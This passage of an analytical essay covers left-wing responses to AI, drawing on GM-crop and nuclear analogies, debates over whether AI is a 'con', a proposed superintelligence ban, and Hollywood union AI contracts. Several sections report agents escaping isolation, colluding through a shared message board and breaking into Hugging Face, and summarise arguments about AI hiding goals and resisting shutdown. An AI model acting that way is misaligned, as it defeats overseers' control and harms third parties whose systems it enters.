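Some greens have also come to support nuclear power. Finland's Green party adopted a pro-nuclear programme in 2022, although opposition to reactors remains close to a fixed feature of green politics in Germany.

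### The European campaign against GM crops

In 1996 Europe imported American soybeans that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. The timing was bad for Monsanto because that March the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe.

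Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the protests against genetically modified (GM) crops, with support from consumer groups and organic farmers. The future King Charles III criticized GM food in a newspaper article in 1998. In France the same year, José Bové and other members of the Confédération Paysanne, a left-wing farmers' union, destroyed GM maize. British activists, including the head of Greenpeace UK, tore up a trial crop in Norfolk in 1999, and a jury acquitted them of criminal damage. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The European Union approved no new GM crops for cultivation or food between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban GM cultivation on their territory. Europe still imports large quantities of GM soy to feed livestock.

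Campaigners against genetically modified crops objected partly to possible harm and partly to the power of seed companies. Monsanto's contracts forbade American farmers to save its patented seed for replanting, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against an Indiana farmer who had grown later generations of it without paying. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, when a handful of companies already sold much of the world's commercial seed. Farmers who plant conventional hybrids also buy new seed each year, so genetic modification did not create their dependence on seed companies by itself. But it gave companies more to patent, and the first big product was a crop designed for use with its maker's herbicide.

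The evidence on safety has largely contradicted the campaigners. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also found no conclusive proof that the crops had caused environmental problems, but it called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Fears about heavier use of weedkiller were therefore better founded than fears about the health of people eating GM soy.

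### Golden Rice

In 2000, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, scientists in Europe, announced that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds and kills large numbers of poor children in countries where people eat little but rice. Public research institutes developed the crop further, and its inventors arranged for poor farmers to get it without paying a licence fee and to save seed for replanting.

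Golden Rice helps separate objections to corporate ownership from objections to the technology, since someone who opposed GM crops only because Monsanto controlled them could have accepted it. Greenpeace opposed it, arguing that varied diets and vitamin supplements were safer remedies for vitamin A deficiency. Many opponents also suspected that a charitable product would open the way for commercial ones. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to end its opposition.

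The Philippines approved commercial growing of golden rice in 2021, but its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 (PhilRice, 2024). Farmers' groups and Greenpeace had won a "writ of kalikasan", a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Greenpeace (2024) called the ruling "a monumental win" for Filipino farmers. In Scoop's *Victory Against GM Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines Court* (2024), campaigners called the rejection of the crop a symbol of resistance to corporate control of agriculture, although PhilRice, a public institute, had developed the local variety. PhilRice has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision.

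Technical problems caused part of the delay to Golden Rice since 2000. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and breeders then struggled to produce plants that yielded as well as local varieties. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these problems, not activists, had held the crop back until then. The 2024 court ruling, by contrast, stopped farmers who were already growing the rice.

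### Whether the opposition was left-wing

Many of the people who organised against GM crops belonged to the green left, but public concern about GM foods was about equally common in both US parties. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans about food in 2016, 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods. The parties were further apart on nuclear power. In a Pew energy survey, 69 per cent of Republicans and 52 per cent of Democrats favoured more nuclear plants.

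In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 61 per cent of respondents disagreed that governments should encourage GM food. Opposition that broad must have included many people in the centre and on the right, though the figure doesn't show whether left-wing Europeans were more hostile than others. Right-wing governments have also acted against the crops. Hungary's constitution, which Viktor Orbán's nationalist party passed in 2011, commits the country to farming without GM organisms.

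Critics can fairly use GM crops as a warning to Greenpeace, but there is only weak evidence that the left as a whole was unusually hostile to the crops. Many opponents from all parties told researchers they would ban GM food whatever its benefits, which suggests that moral conviction is not unique to the left either.

### The route to self-defeat

Núñez-Mujica and colleagues argue that the party most committed to fighting climate change locked Germany into higher emissions. Arguments of this kind make three claims, each of which needs separate evidence: that a movement blocked a technology, that something worse replaced it, and that the movement's own goal suffered as a result.

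| Claim | Evidence needed | German reactors | Golden Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movement blocked the technology | A comparison with similar places or periods where opposition was weaker | Good for 2011, when working reactors closed for political reasons | Good for the 2024 ruling, disputed for earlier delays |
| Something worse filled the gap | An estimate of what people would otherwise have used | Good: mostly coal and imports | Partial: ordinary rice, but also supplements |
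| The movement's own goal suffered | Proof that campaigners held the goal, and that losses exceeded gains | Good for the climate, weaker for safety | Good for child health, weaker for farmers' independence |

The last claim, that the movement defeated its own goals, is the easiest to get wrong because a movement's goals change. Few people at Wyhl in 1975 were thinking about carbon dioxide. Some leading American environmentalists of that period openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as what *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* calls a "bridge fuel". They were mistaken about air pollution, but they were not undermining their own climate policy, because they did not yet have one. The charge fits the Greens of 2011 much better, since they wanted to cut emissions and still pressed to close reactors before coal plants.

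The coalition that negotiated the phase-out in 2000 also guaranteed high prices for renewable electricity that year, and German demand then helped make solar panels cheap around the world. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the phase-out had encouraged more renewable power within Germany, their estimate of the phase-out's annual cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. They did not count benefits abroad. Germany could presumably have subsidised solar panels and kept its reactors, but the Greens might not have been strong enough to pass the subsidy without the anti-nuclear movement behind them.

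The comparison with AI is weakest on what replaces the rejected technology. Coal and uranium produce the same electricity, so economists can work out what replaced a closed reactor. AI has no single substitute. If translators keep it out of their agency, people do the translating, which is what the translators want. For people who fear superintelligence, the substitute might be worse, such as a less careful laboratory in another country. Their opposition would then defeat its own purpose, but showing this requires evidence about how foreign laboratories and governments would respond, and a treaty could change that response.

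By 2011, researchers had decades of records on deaths from coal and reactor accidents. Evidence on the harms and benefits of recent AI covers only a few years, and no movement has yet kept AI out of a large country long enough to measure the result. Golden Rice is a closer parallel to AI than nuclear power is. A critic who objects only to corporate ownership should be willing to judge a public model, such as Switzerland's Apertus, by different standards from a commercial one.

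## The argument that AI is a con, and the left's split over its dangers

Many left-wing critics of AI deny that it works as its makers claim, whereas opponents of nuclear power never denied that reactors produced electricity, and opponents of GM soybeans knew that the plants survived the weedkiller. The AI critics' argument started in linguistics with a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus and the parrot

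Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected to fellow researchers' claims that language models "understood" text. They defined form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and the speaker's communicative intent, which concerns something outside language. In their account, understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. They concluded that a model that learns only by predicting text has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it processes, because its training data contains expressions but not the intents behind them.

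In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from their statistical patterns. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say a lot. Then a bear attacks A, who has only sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

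A year later Bender wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, and others. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

The parrot metaphor takes up only a few lines of the paper, which is mostly about the problems with building ever larger models. These include energy use, expense that shuts out smaller research groups, and training text that overrepresents some people. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men. The paper also warns that readers trust fluent text. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because translation software had translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

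According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Google said she had resigned. Readers on the left came to know the paper as research that a large company had tried to keep its name off.

### From linguistics to the magazines

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna turned the academic argument into a popular attack on the industry. They had been mocking exaggerated claims on a podcast since 2022, and wrote the book in late 2024 to help readers recognise this bubble and prevent the next one. It opens with a 2023 meeting in Washington at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna say such estimates are "based in fantasy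 rather than data or empirical fact" and let the powerful ignore people whom AI has already hurt.

Two of the book's examples show different kinds of harm. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because face-recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a picture of a thief. In the other example, teenagers used apps to make fake nude images of their classmates. Only the arrest fits the idea that AI is a con, since the face-recognition software failed, whereas the apps hurt people because they work.

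By early 2026 the argument was common in left-wing magazines. In passages quoted by Kagan-Kans, The Nation wrote that AI knows things only "in the same way that a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5", and The New York Review of Books wrote that chatbots "regurgitate and rearrange fragments" of earlier texts. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

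*Large Language Muddle* (2025), from the literary magazine n+1, told writers to stop consoling themselves with the charm of human failings and go on the attack: "AI, not the human mind, is the weak, narrow, crude machine." It also called the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest feat of marketing. The computer scientist John McCarthy, quoted in Merchant's *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), admitted in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to raise money for a summer study.

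### Understanding, performance and money

Writers who call AI a con usually combine three claims: that the models do not understand anything, that they cannot do what companies promise, and that the investment in them is a swindle. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

The claim about understanding is mainly philosophical, but Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, as the octopus failed when asked for help with the bear. Current chatbots give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks. A defender of the argument can reply that companies no longer train models only to predict text. They also use images, people's ratings of answers, and checks on whether programs run, and some of this may supply the connection to the world that the octopus lacked. If so, the original argument was sound but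 no longer applies to current chatbots.

Another defence is to say that a machine could pass every test without understanding anything. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are perfect, but Searle held that nobody in the room understands them.

*Marxism in the Age of AI* (Villarreal, 2026) takes the opposite view, that learning and using linguistic signs simply is intelligence. It borrows the scholar Leif Weatherby's phrase "remainder humanism" for the habit of defining as human whatever machines cannot yet do. This is a fair complaint about critics who change their definition as machines improve, but it doesn't answer Searle, whose argument never depended on a particular ability. The two sides could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent,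 and translators can lose work to it whichever side is right.

### A forecast and its test

Claims about what AI can do are easier to check. In September 2025, n+1's editors predicted that AI's "dizzying pace of improvement, already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Others expected the same. Newport (2025), in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, explained that companies had made the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 by building larger models and training them on more text. When further increases brought smaller gains, the companies turned to additional training on particular kinds of tasks. It was reasonable to suspect that this would help less.

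The forecast was wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. AI systems had already solved other mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

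In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another reached the internet, found a way to exchange messages, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure of control, but the agents' actions also required considerable skill. Villarreal points out that machines could not do such things a year earlier.

Critics can still say that the systems recombined existing ideas, but that is little evidence of the systems' limits if recombining known techniques is enough to settle a famous problem. This weakens n+1's argument that the machines were crude, and would stay so, because they recombined ideas. Villarreal accepts that most of the mathematical results came from applying known techniques where nobody had tried them, and that the intrusions combined familiar exploits. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster goes further, saying that OpenAI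 took up a method from unpublished work, which the company denies.

### Errors, profits and a possible bubble

The critics' best reply is that AI's mistakes are much harder to catch in ordinary work, such as a diagnosis or a legal brief, than in mathematics or hacking. A computer can check a proof line by line, and an intruder soon learns whether a break-in has succeeded, so in both cases a system can discard its failures. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated claims have encouraged the use of AI in war and health care before it is ready, and that people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes. Even a system that is right 95 times in 100 may save no money if somebody has to read all 100 answers to find the five bad ones.

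Employers may also have cut jobs before AI could do them. The LPE Project, a forum for left-leaning legal scholars, says some companies that claimed to have replaced workers with AI later quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers, while others use the threat of replacement to make staff accept lower pay and heavier workloads. It concludes that the main danger to American jobs is a crash in AI investment, not automation. The examples show that some employers overestimated AI or used it as an excuse, but not how many jobs the better models of 2026 will eliminate.

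Ed Zitron, author of *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), writes a newsletter analysing the AI bubble and the finances of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) treats exaggeration as built into an economy driven by venture capital, in which investors fund young companies based on a story about the future. On that view, hype would persist even if every executive were sincere.

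n+1 also predicted that the bubble would burst. It gave no date, and by early December 2026 there had been no general crash. A crash would not show that AI had failed, however. Many British investors lost their savings in railway shares in the 1840s, and the railways went on carrying passengers. Nor would it show that anyone had lied. A con requires sellers who know that their promises are false, or who don't care, whereas people can inflate a bubble by honestly believing too much.

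Some left-wing critics would therefore drop the argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says the industry's plans would disenfranchise the public and devalue people's skills "whether or not the technology even works well", though it adds that the technology often doesn't. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix points out that calling something hype is a technical claim about whether it is feasible or true. Blix thinks AI is better understood as a series of political projects, and that ending the hype would solve hardly any of the problems. This position is safer than n+1's because it would still hold if the technology improved.

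### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel had in mind academics and journalists who accepted a company's boasts and added only that the results would be terrible. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes Doctorow's favourite example, the "mind-control ray" that Meta supposedly possesses. When Meta's critics warn that its advertising can make people buy anything, they repeat what the company tells investors.

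Merchant applied a similar idea to AI early on, in a newspaper column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be" (discussed in an interview with him, Hendrix, 2023). If a product might end the world, investors may conclude that it must be powerful, and governments that they need it before their rivals get it.

Criti-hype is a good reason to ask who gains from a warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. A drug company might overstate both the strength and the dangers of a medicine, and doctors would still need a trial to find out what it does. The idea also counts against much of the left's own criticism. A union that warns that AI will soon replace half its members is repeating the sales pitch that AI companies make to employers, and the LPE Project asks policymakers to reject the dominant account of AI partly because that account helps employers bully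 workers.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

When Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, they accepted the AI industry's warnings as true and used them to argue against the industry. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement.

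The sponsors relied heavily on that summer's events. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, they quoted messages that investigators had recovered from the OpenAI agents, including "We should obey collective", and said that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. They also reminded Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of their promises to stop or pause development if a technology became too dangerous to handle safely. Sanders combined the fear of losing control of machines with an older objection to who controls them when he objected to leaving the future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

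Besides the permanent ban and the temporary pause on advanced development, the bill would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor the most capable models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

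*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. It includes any system able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in many kinds of task, and any that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most writers on the subject reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability, but the bill would also cover a machine that only equalled people. A lawyer could argue that some products already on the market come close, though much would depend on how the final text defined "a broad range of domains".

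### Four articles in Jacobin

Within days Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Employees had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Coxon's came during a public backlash against AI. Fortune (2026) argues that there was no such backlash when the scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave his warning in 2023, so he had to persuade people on its merits alone.

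Jacobin, the best-known American socialist magazine, published four articles that month disagreeing about how to respond. On 8 September, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, took the existential risks seriously and argued that managing them would mean confronting the industry's concentrated power. Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer who had called the risk "100 percent bullshit" on social media, replied on the 16th that talk of extinction was a sales pitch. The next day, Leigh Phillips argued that the alarm was justified. Branko Marcetic's article on present harms in war and health care followed on the 24th.

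Seymour makes the most developed case against the fear. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he starts with a theory he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a machine can become very capable without acquiring good aims. In training, it might pick up an aim its designers did not intend. It would then have a reason to hide this aim, resist being switched off and gather resources, since all three would help it achieve the aim.

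Seymour objects that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. He calls it "just a fixed function that iterates whenever it is used", with no inner life and no persistence over time. Researchers may say it has a goal because this helps them predict what it will do, but that goal is only their description of a regular pattern in its output. In his view, Bostrom's followers mistake this description for a real cause that can produce further goals.

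This warning about language is useful, but it does less to rule out the danger than Seymour suggests. He concedes that attributing goals to models predicts their behaviour well in a range of tests, and a regulator needs little more than that, since a system can affect the world without having wishes. The OpenAI agents also stored messages on a shared board that other agents could read, so a plan could persist even though each model was a fixed function. None of this shows that a model would form a lasting hidden aim to disempower people. Settling that question requires evidence about how trained systems behave, which a definition of "goal" cannot provide.

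Seymour believes that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but that their fear still serves their industry by justifying the AI race, because each laboratory can say that a less careful one would otherwise get there first. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, compares AI employees to people who lock themselves in a bathroom and tell ghost stories by torchlight until they frighten themselves. He thinks this explains how a company can expand its sales team while worrying that its product has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity.

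Phillips accepts that technology companies have a long record of exaggeration, and that people have predicted disasters, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, that never came. But he argues in Jacobin that false alarms don't rule out a real danger, since the wolf does come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He points out that many people calling for precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers who don't profit from AI. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI could endanger the banking system, and the British government's AI Security Institute now focuses on cyberattacks and catastrophic risks.

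These witnesses are good evidence that the alarm is not all marketing. They are weaker evidence for extinction, because a governor's fear for the banks is not a prediction that everyone will die. Phillips half concedes this, arguing that AI could be far more dangerous than sceptics admit even if extinction is unlikely. To that extent, the claim he defends is different from the one Seymour attacks. Bender and Hanna also have a point about the numbers. A figure such as Hubinger's 10 per cent is a judgement rather than a measurement, though that is no reason to put the risk at zero.

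### Using a fear one does not share

Other writers tried to avoid settling the probability of extinction. Nathan Robinson, who founded the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, asked on social media how AI was supposed to cause extinction. The magazine's *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argued that AI risks catastrophe whether or not it kills everyone, and asked why private companies should have such power. The argument in the title is awkward for the laboratories because it depends only on what their own staff believe.

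Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, told readers not to worry about AI going rogue and killing everyone. Merchant argued that the systems that hacked other companies did so because people had programmed and directed them, and that the real danger comes from corporations that build tools for surveillance and automation. Merchant thought the fear had caught on because the public already distrusted these corporations, resented their data centres and had read a year of alarming headlines. But Merchant also thought the fear "may help fuel the movement against" the companies.

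This gives sceptics a practical reason to support Sanders. If superintelligence is impossible, they lose nothing by banning it permanently, while the temporary pause would still restrain real companies. But people who fear a rogue machine may be satisfied once a company promises to build a safe one. Twelve days later Merchant was much less hopeful, warning that the extinction story was prevailing and would leave Anthropic and OpenAI positioned to make enormous profits. Campaigners who invoke a fear they don't share also risk their credibility if the public later finds out.

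### A Marxist case that human-level AI is coming

Villarreal, writing in the socialist magazine Cosmonaut in October, went further than Phillips and argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across all tasks, was a real possibility that Marxists should plan for. Villarreal stood by a 2023 guess that it might arrive by 2040, while accepting that there was an investment bubble and that nobody should take the laboratories' claims on trust. But Villarreal complained that left-wing writers had distorted their view of politics by dismissing the whole subject as marketing or as the fantasy of internet cults.

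The essay calls such a system an "artificial universal machine". A loom does only one kind of work, so employers have always had to hire people, who can learn almost any kind, to do what their machines could not. A universal machine would end that dependence. Villarreal expects it to begin a new phase of class struggle with a different economic logic. If that is right, strikes would lose much of their force, because they work only when an employer needs the people who have walked out.

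The 2026 results in mathematics and hacking make this forecast more credible but don't confirm it, because that work is done entirely on computers and Villarreal's universal machine also needs robots with skilful hands. A socialist might reasonably doubt the date, but expecting the technology to stall is also a forecast, and n+1's version has already proved wrong.

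## Work and authorship: from the 2023 writers' strike to 2026

In 2023 the Hollywood studios still needed writers, so a strike could still put pressure on them. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television screenwriters, used that leverage to win some of the first contract terms on generative AI in any industry.

### What the writers asked for and what they got

WGA (2023), a list of proposals the guild published just before the strike, included a short entry on AI. The guild wanted to ban using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using its output as source material, and training it on scripts written under the contract. The studios, which bargain together, rejected this and offered annual meetings about new technology. Most of the dispute was about staffing, minimum pay and streaming. The guild valued its whole package at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at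 $86 million.

The writers walked out on 2 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coyle reported in *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles* (2023) that AI had seemed a lesser demand, but that no issue resonated more during the walkout. The studios wanted to put off the subject until 2026.

The writers' main worry was fees. Studios pay much less for revising a script than for writing one. According to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), writers expected studios to generate a first draft with AI and then hire a person only to revise it. Even a bad draft would let studios pay the lower fee.

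In August 2023 the studios promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI produced part of a script. The guild rejected the offer (Good Morning America, *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*). The strike ended on 27 September after 148 days, the second-longest in the guild's history (Axios, *Writers strike officially over, ending second-longest walkout in WGA history*, 2023).

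WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises the terms. Under them, AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as literary material. A studio that gives someone an AI-generated script must say so, and pay and credit that person as the first writer. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to. Like the stockingers of 1811, the guild was bargaining over how employers used a machine.

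The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts. Both sides called the law "uncertain and rapidly developing" and reserved their rights in a clause quoted in the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The rule on AI drafts covers only material that nobody has published or exploited before, so a studio might still be able to adapt a published AI-generated novel on ordinary terms.

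The media executive Barry Diller said the writers had ended up with "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". He understates the value of the rule on first drafts, which removed the saving that writers feared studios would seek. His criticism is stronger on jobs, since none of the AI clauses requires a studio to hire anyone.

### The contracts of 2026

In the next round of negotiations, the guild asked for payment whenever a studio licenses scripts to an AI company, but didn't get it. Under the new contract, which runs until May 2030, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the terms, including payment, but the studio could hold that discussion and pay nothing. The guild had other priorities, above all its health fund, which it expects to receive at least $321 million in additional contributions.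 Members approved the deal with 90.4 per cent of 4,738 votes, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026).

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023. By 2026 its members were worried about synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that don't copy any particular actor. The best known was Tilly Norwood. The union was expected to propose a "Tilly Tax", under which a production using a synthetic performer would pay what a human would have earned into a fund. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because the studios' use of such performers was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

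The studios agreed instead to use union performers "overwhelmingly". A producer who wants a synthetic performer for a role that a member could play must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who has to consent and be paid. If talks fail, an arbitrator can award more than a human would have earned. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks this uncertainty and the month or so that a dispute would take will put companies off. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that members approved the contract with 91 per cent in favour, on a turnout of 19 per cent.

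Directors reached a deal in June that reaffirmed a 2023 rule that a person must do guild members' work and gave directors control over AI-generated footage, their guild announced (DGA, 2026). Video-game companies must now report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a digital replica and how they calculated the performer's pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*.

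In bargaining over AI, studios agreed to notice, consent and arbitration more readily than to pay money. Still, few workers elsewhere could have won as much. Hollywood unions bargain with nearly all the major employers at once, while only about 9 per cent of American workers belonged to any union in 2024. Unions also disagree about AI, since building unions support the construction of data centres, which employs their members.

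### AI as pressure on pay

The writers' fear of becoming cheap revisers is an example of what Cory Doctorow calls a "reverse centaur". In discussions of automation, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like a human head directing a horse's body. A reverse centaur is a person who assists the machine. In Doctorow's example, a hospital could buy AI to give its radiologists a second opinion, which would cost more and catch more tumours. Or it could dismiss most of them and have the rest approve the AI's readings at speed and take the blame for whatever the AI misses. Doctorow thinks investors are paying for the second arrangement. The distinction is useful because an outsider can check who sets the pace and who answers for the mistakes.

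Hagen Blix, who discusses his book in Convergence Magazine's *Why We Fear AI*, regards AI chiefly as a tool for lowering wages. For example, an agency that once paid for a translation can run the text through a machine and pay a translator a lower rate per word to correct it. The translator still has a job, but more people can do it, and each has less power to refuse the rate. This is close to Braverman's theory of deskilling, and it doesn't require mass unemployment.

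Even a failed attempt at automation can lower pay. Brian Merchant told the podcast host Kelly Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, that a boss can try replacing a few jobs with AI and, if that doesn't work, bring in contract labour to cut costs.

In October 2026, Alex Hanna told Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, that "AI is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class". Hayes added that employers have used AI to monitor, control and devalue workers far more often than to eliminate their jobs.

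Early evidence supports the claim about wages for some freelancers but not for employees. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found in 2023 that after ChatGPT's release, writers and others in exposed occupations on the freelance site Upwork got about 2 per cent fewer jobs and earned about 5 per cent less a month. Using payroll data, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones, but that pay had changed little. If that pattern holds, young employees are losing access to these occupations before pay in them falls.

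### Losing a job to a machine that cannot do it

Left-wing critics often say both that AI can't do people's jobs and that people will lose their jobs to it. Butterick answered that executives need only believe AI can do the work. But an executive who knows AI does worse work might also use it to replace people. Suppose a publisher pays an illustrator $500 for a cover and could generate a worse one for $20. If the worse cover loses the publisher $200 in sales, the publisher still comes out $280 ahead. Employers gain whenever AI saves them more in wages than they lose through lower quality, and they lose less if customers can't tell the difference or can't buy elsewhere.

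Some employers do miscalculate when they use AI to cut costs. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The next year its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again, some of them on a flexible model he compared to Uber's. The case also partly fits Blix's argument about pay.

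A layoff announcement alone can't show which of these things has happened. The table sets out what else a researcher would need to find.

| Explanation | Quality of the work | What happens to the jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI really replaces the worker | As good or better when judges don't know who did it | They stay gone, and output per worker rises |
| The employer accepts worse output | Falls, but profits hold up | They stay gone, or return as lower-paid checking |
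| The employer overestimated AI | Falls, and errors or lost customers cost more than the savings | The firm hires again |
| AI is an excuse | Unaffected by AI, which the firm barely uses | Similar firms without AI make similar cuts |

Any such test would have to cover one occupation at a time and be repeated. An employer who overestimated AI in 2024 may be right about it in 2026, because the models have improved so much.

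### The figure of nearly 100 million jobs

The most widely quoted forecast from the American left came from Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee. In October 2025, they warned in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs within ten years, well over half of the total, including those of 89 per cent of fast-food and counter workers, 64 per cent of accountants and 47 per cent of truck drivers.

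The staff produced the figure by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate 15,638 tasks from a federal database of occupations. The model rated whether AI and other machines could do each task within ten years, using four options: not at all, with a human in the loop, partially, or fully. The staff averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the average into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people employed in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results. They left out some military and creative jobs.

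The weakest step is the conversion of scores into job losses. The method section doesn't give the values assigned to the four answers or explain why a given score should mean a given share of jobs lost. If software does half of a nurse's paperwork, a hospital may keep the nurse and treat more patients. The staff were building on a study by OpenAI researchers, but that study estimated how many tasks language models could affect, not how many people employers would dismiss. The calculation also leaves out the price of the machines, the law and any new jobs.

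It also seems to count some workers twice. The losses given for home health aides (1.57 million, or 40 per cent) and personal care aides (973,000, or 25 per cent) each imply a workforce of about 3.9 million, which is roughly the single figure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for both groups together. The error would be small compared with 97 million, but it suggests that nobody checked the table closely.

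Critics on all sides attacked the use of a chatbot. The conservative commentator James Pethokoukis (2025) called the analysis "Luddite legerdemain". Decca Muldowney also objected to the chatbot's use in the newsletter of Bender and Hanna's podcast. The LPE Project accused Sanders of repeating the industry's own story. Because the forecast came from a chatbot, anyone who thinks chatbots make things up has to discount it too.

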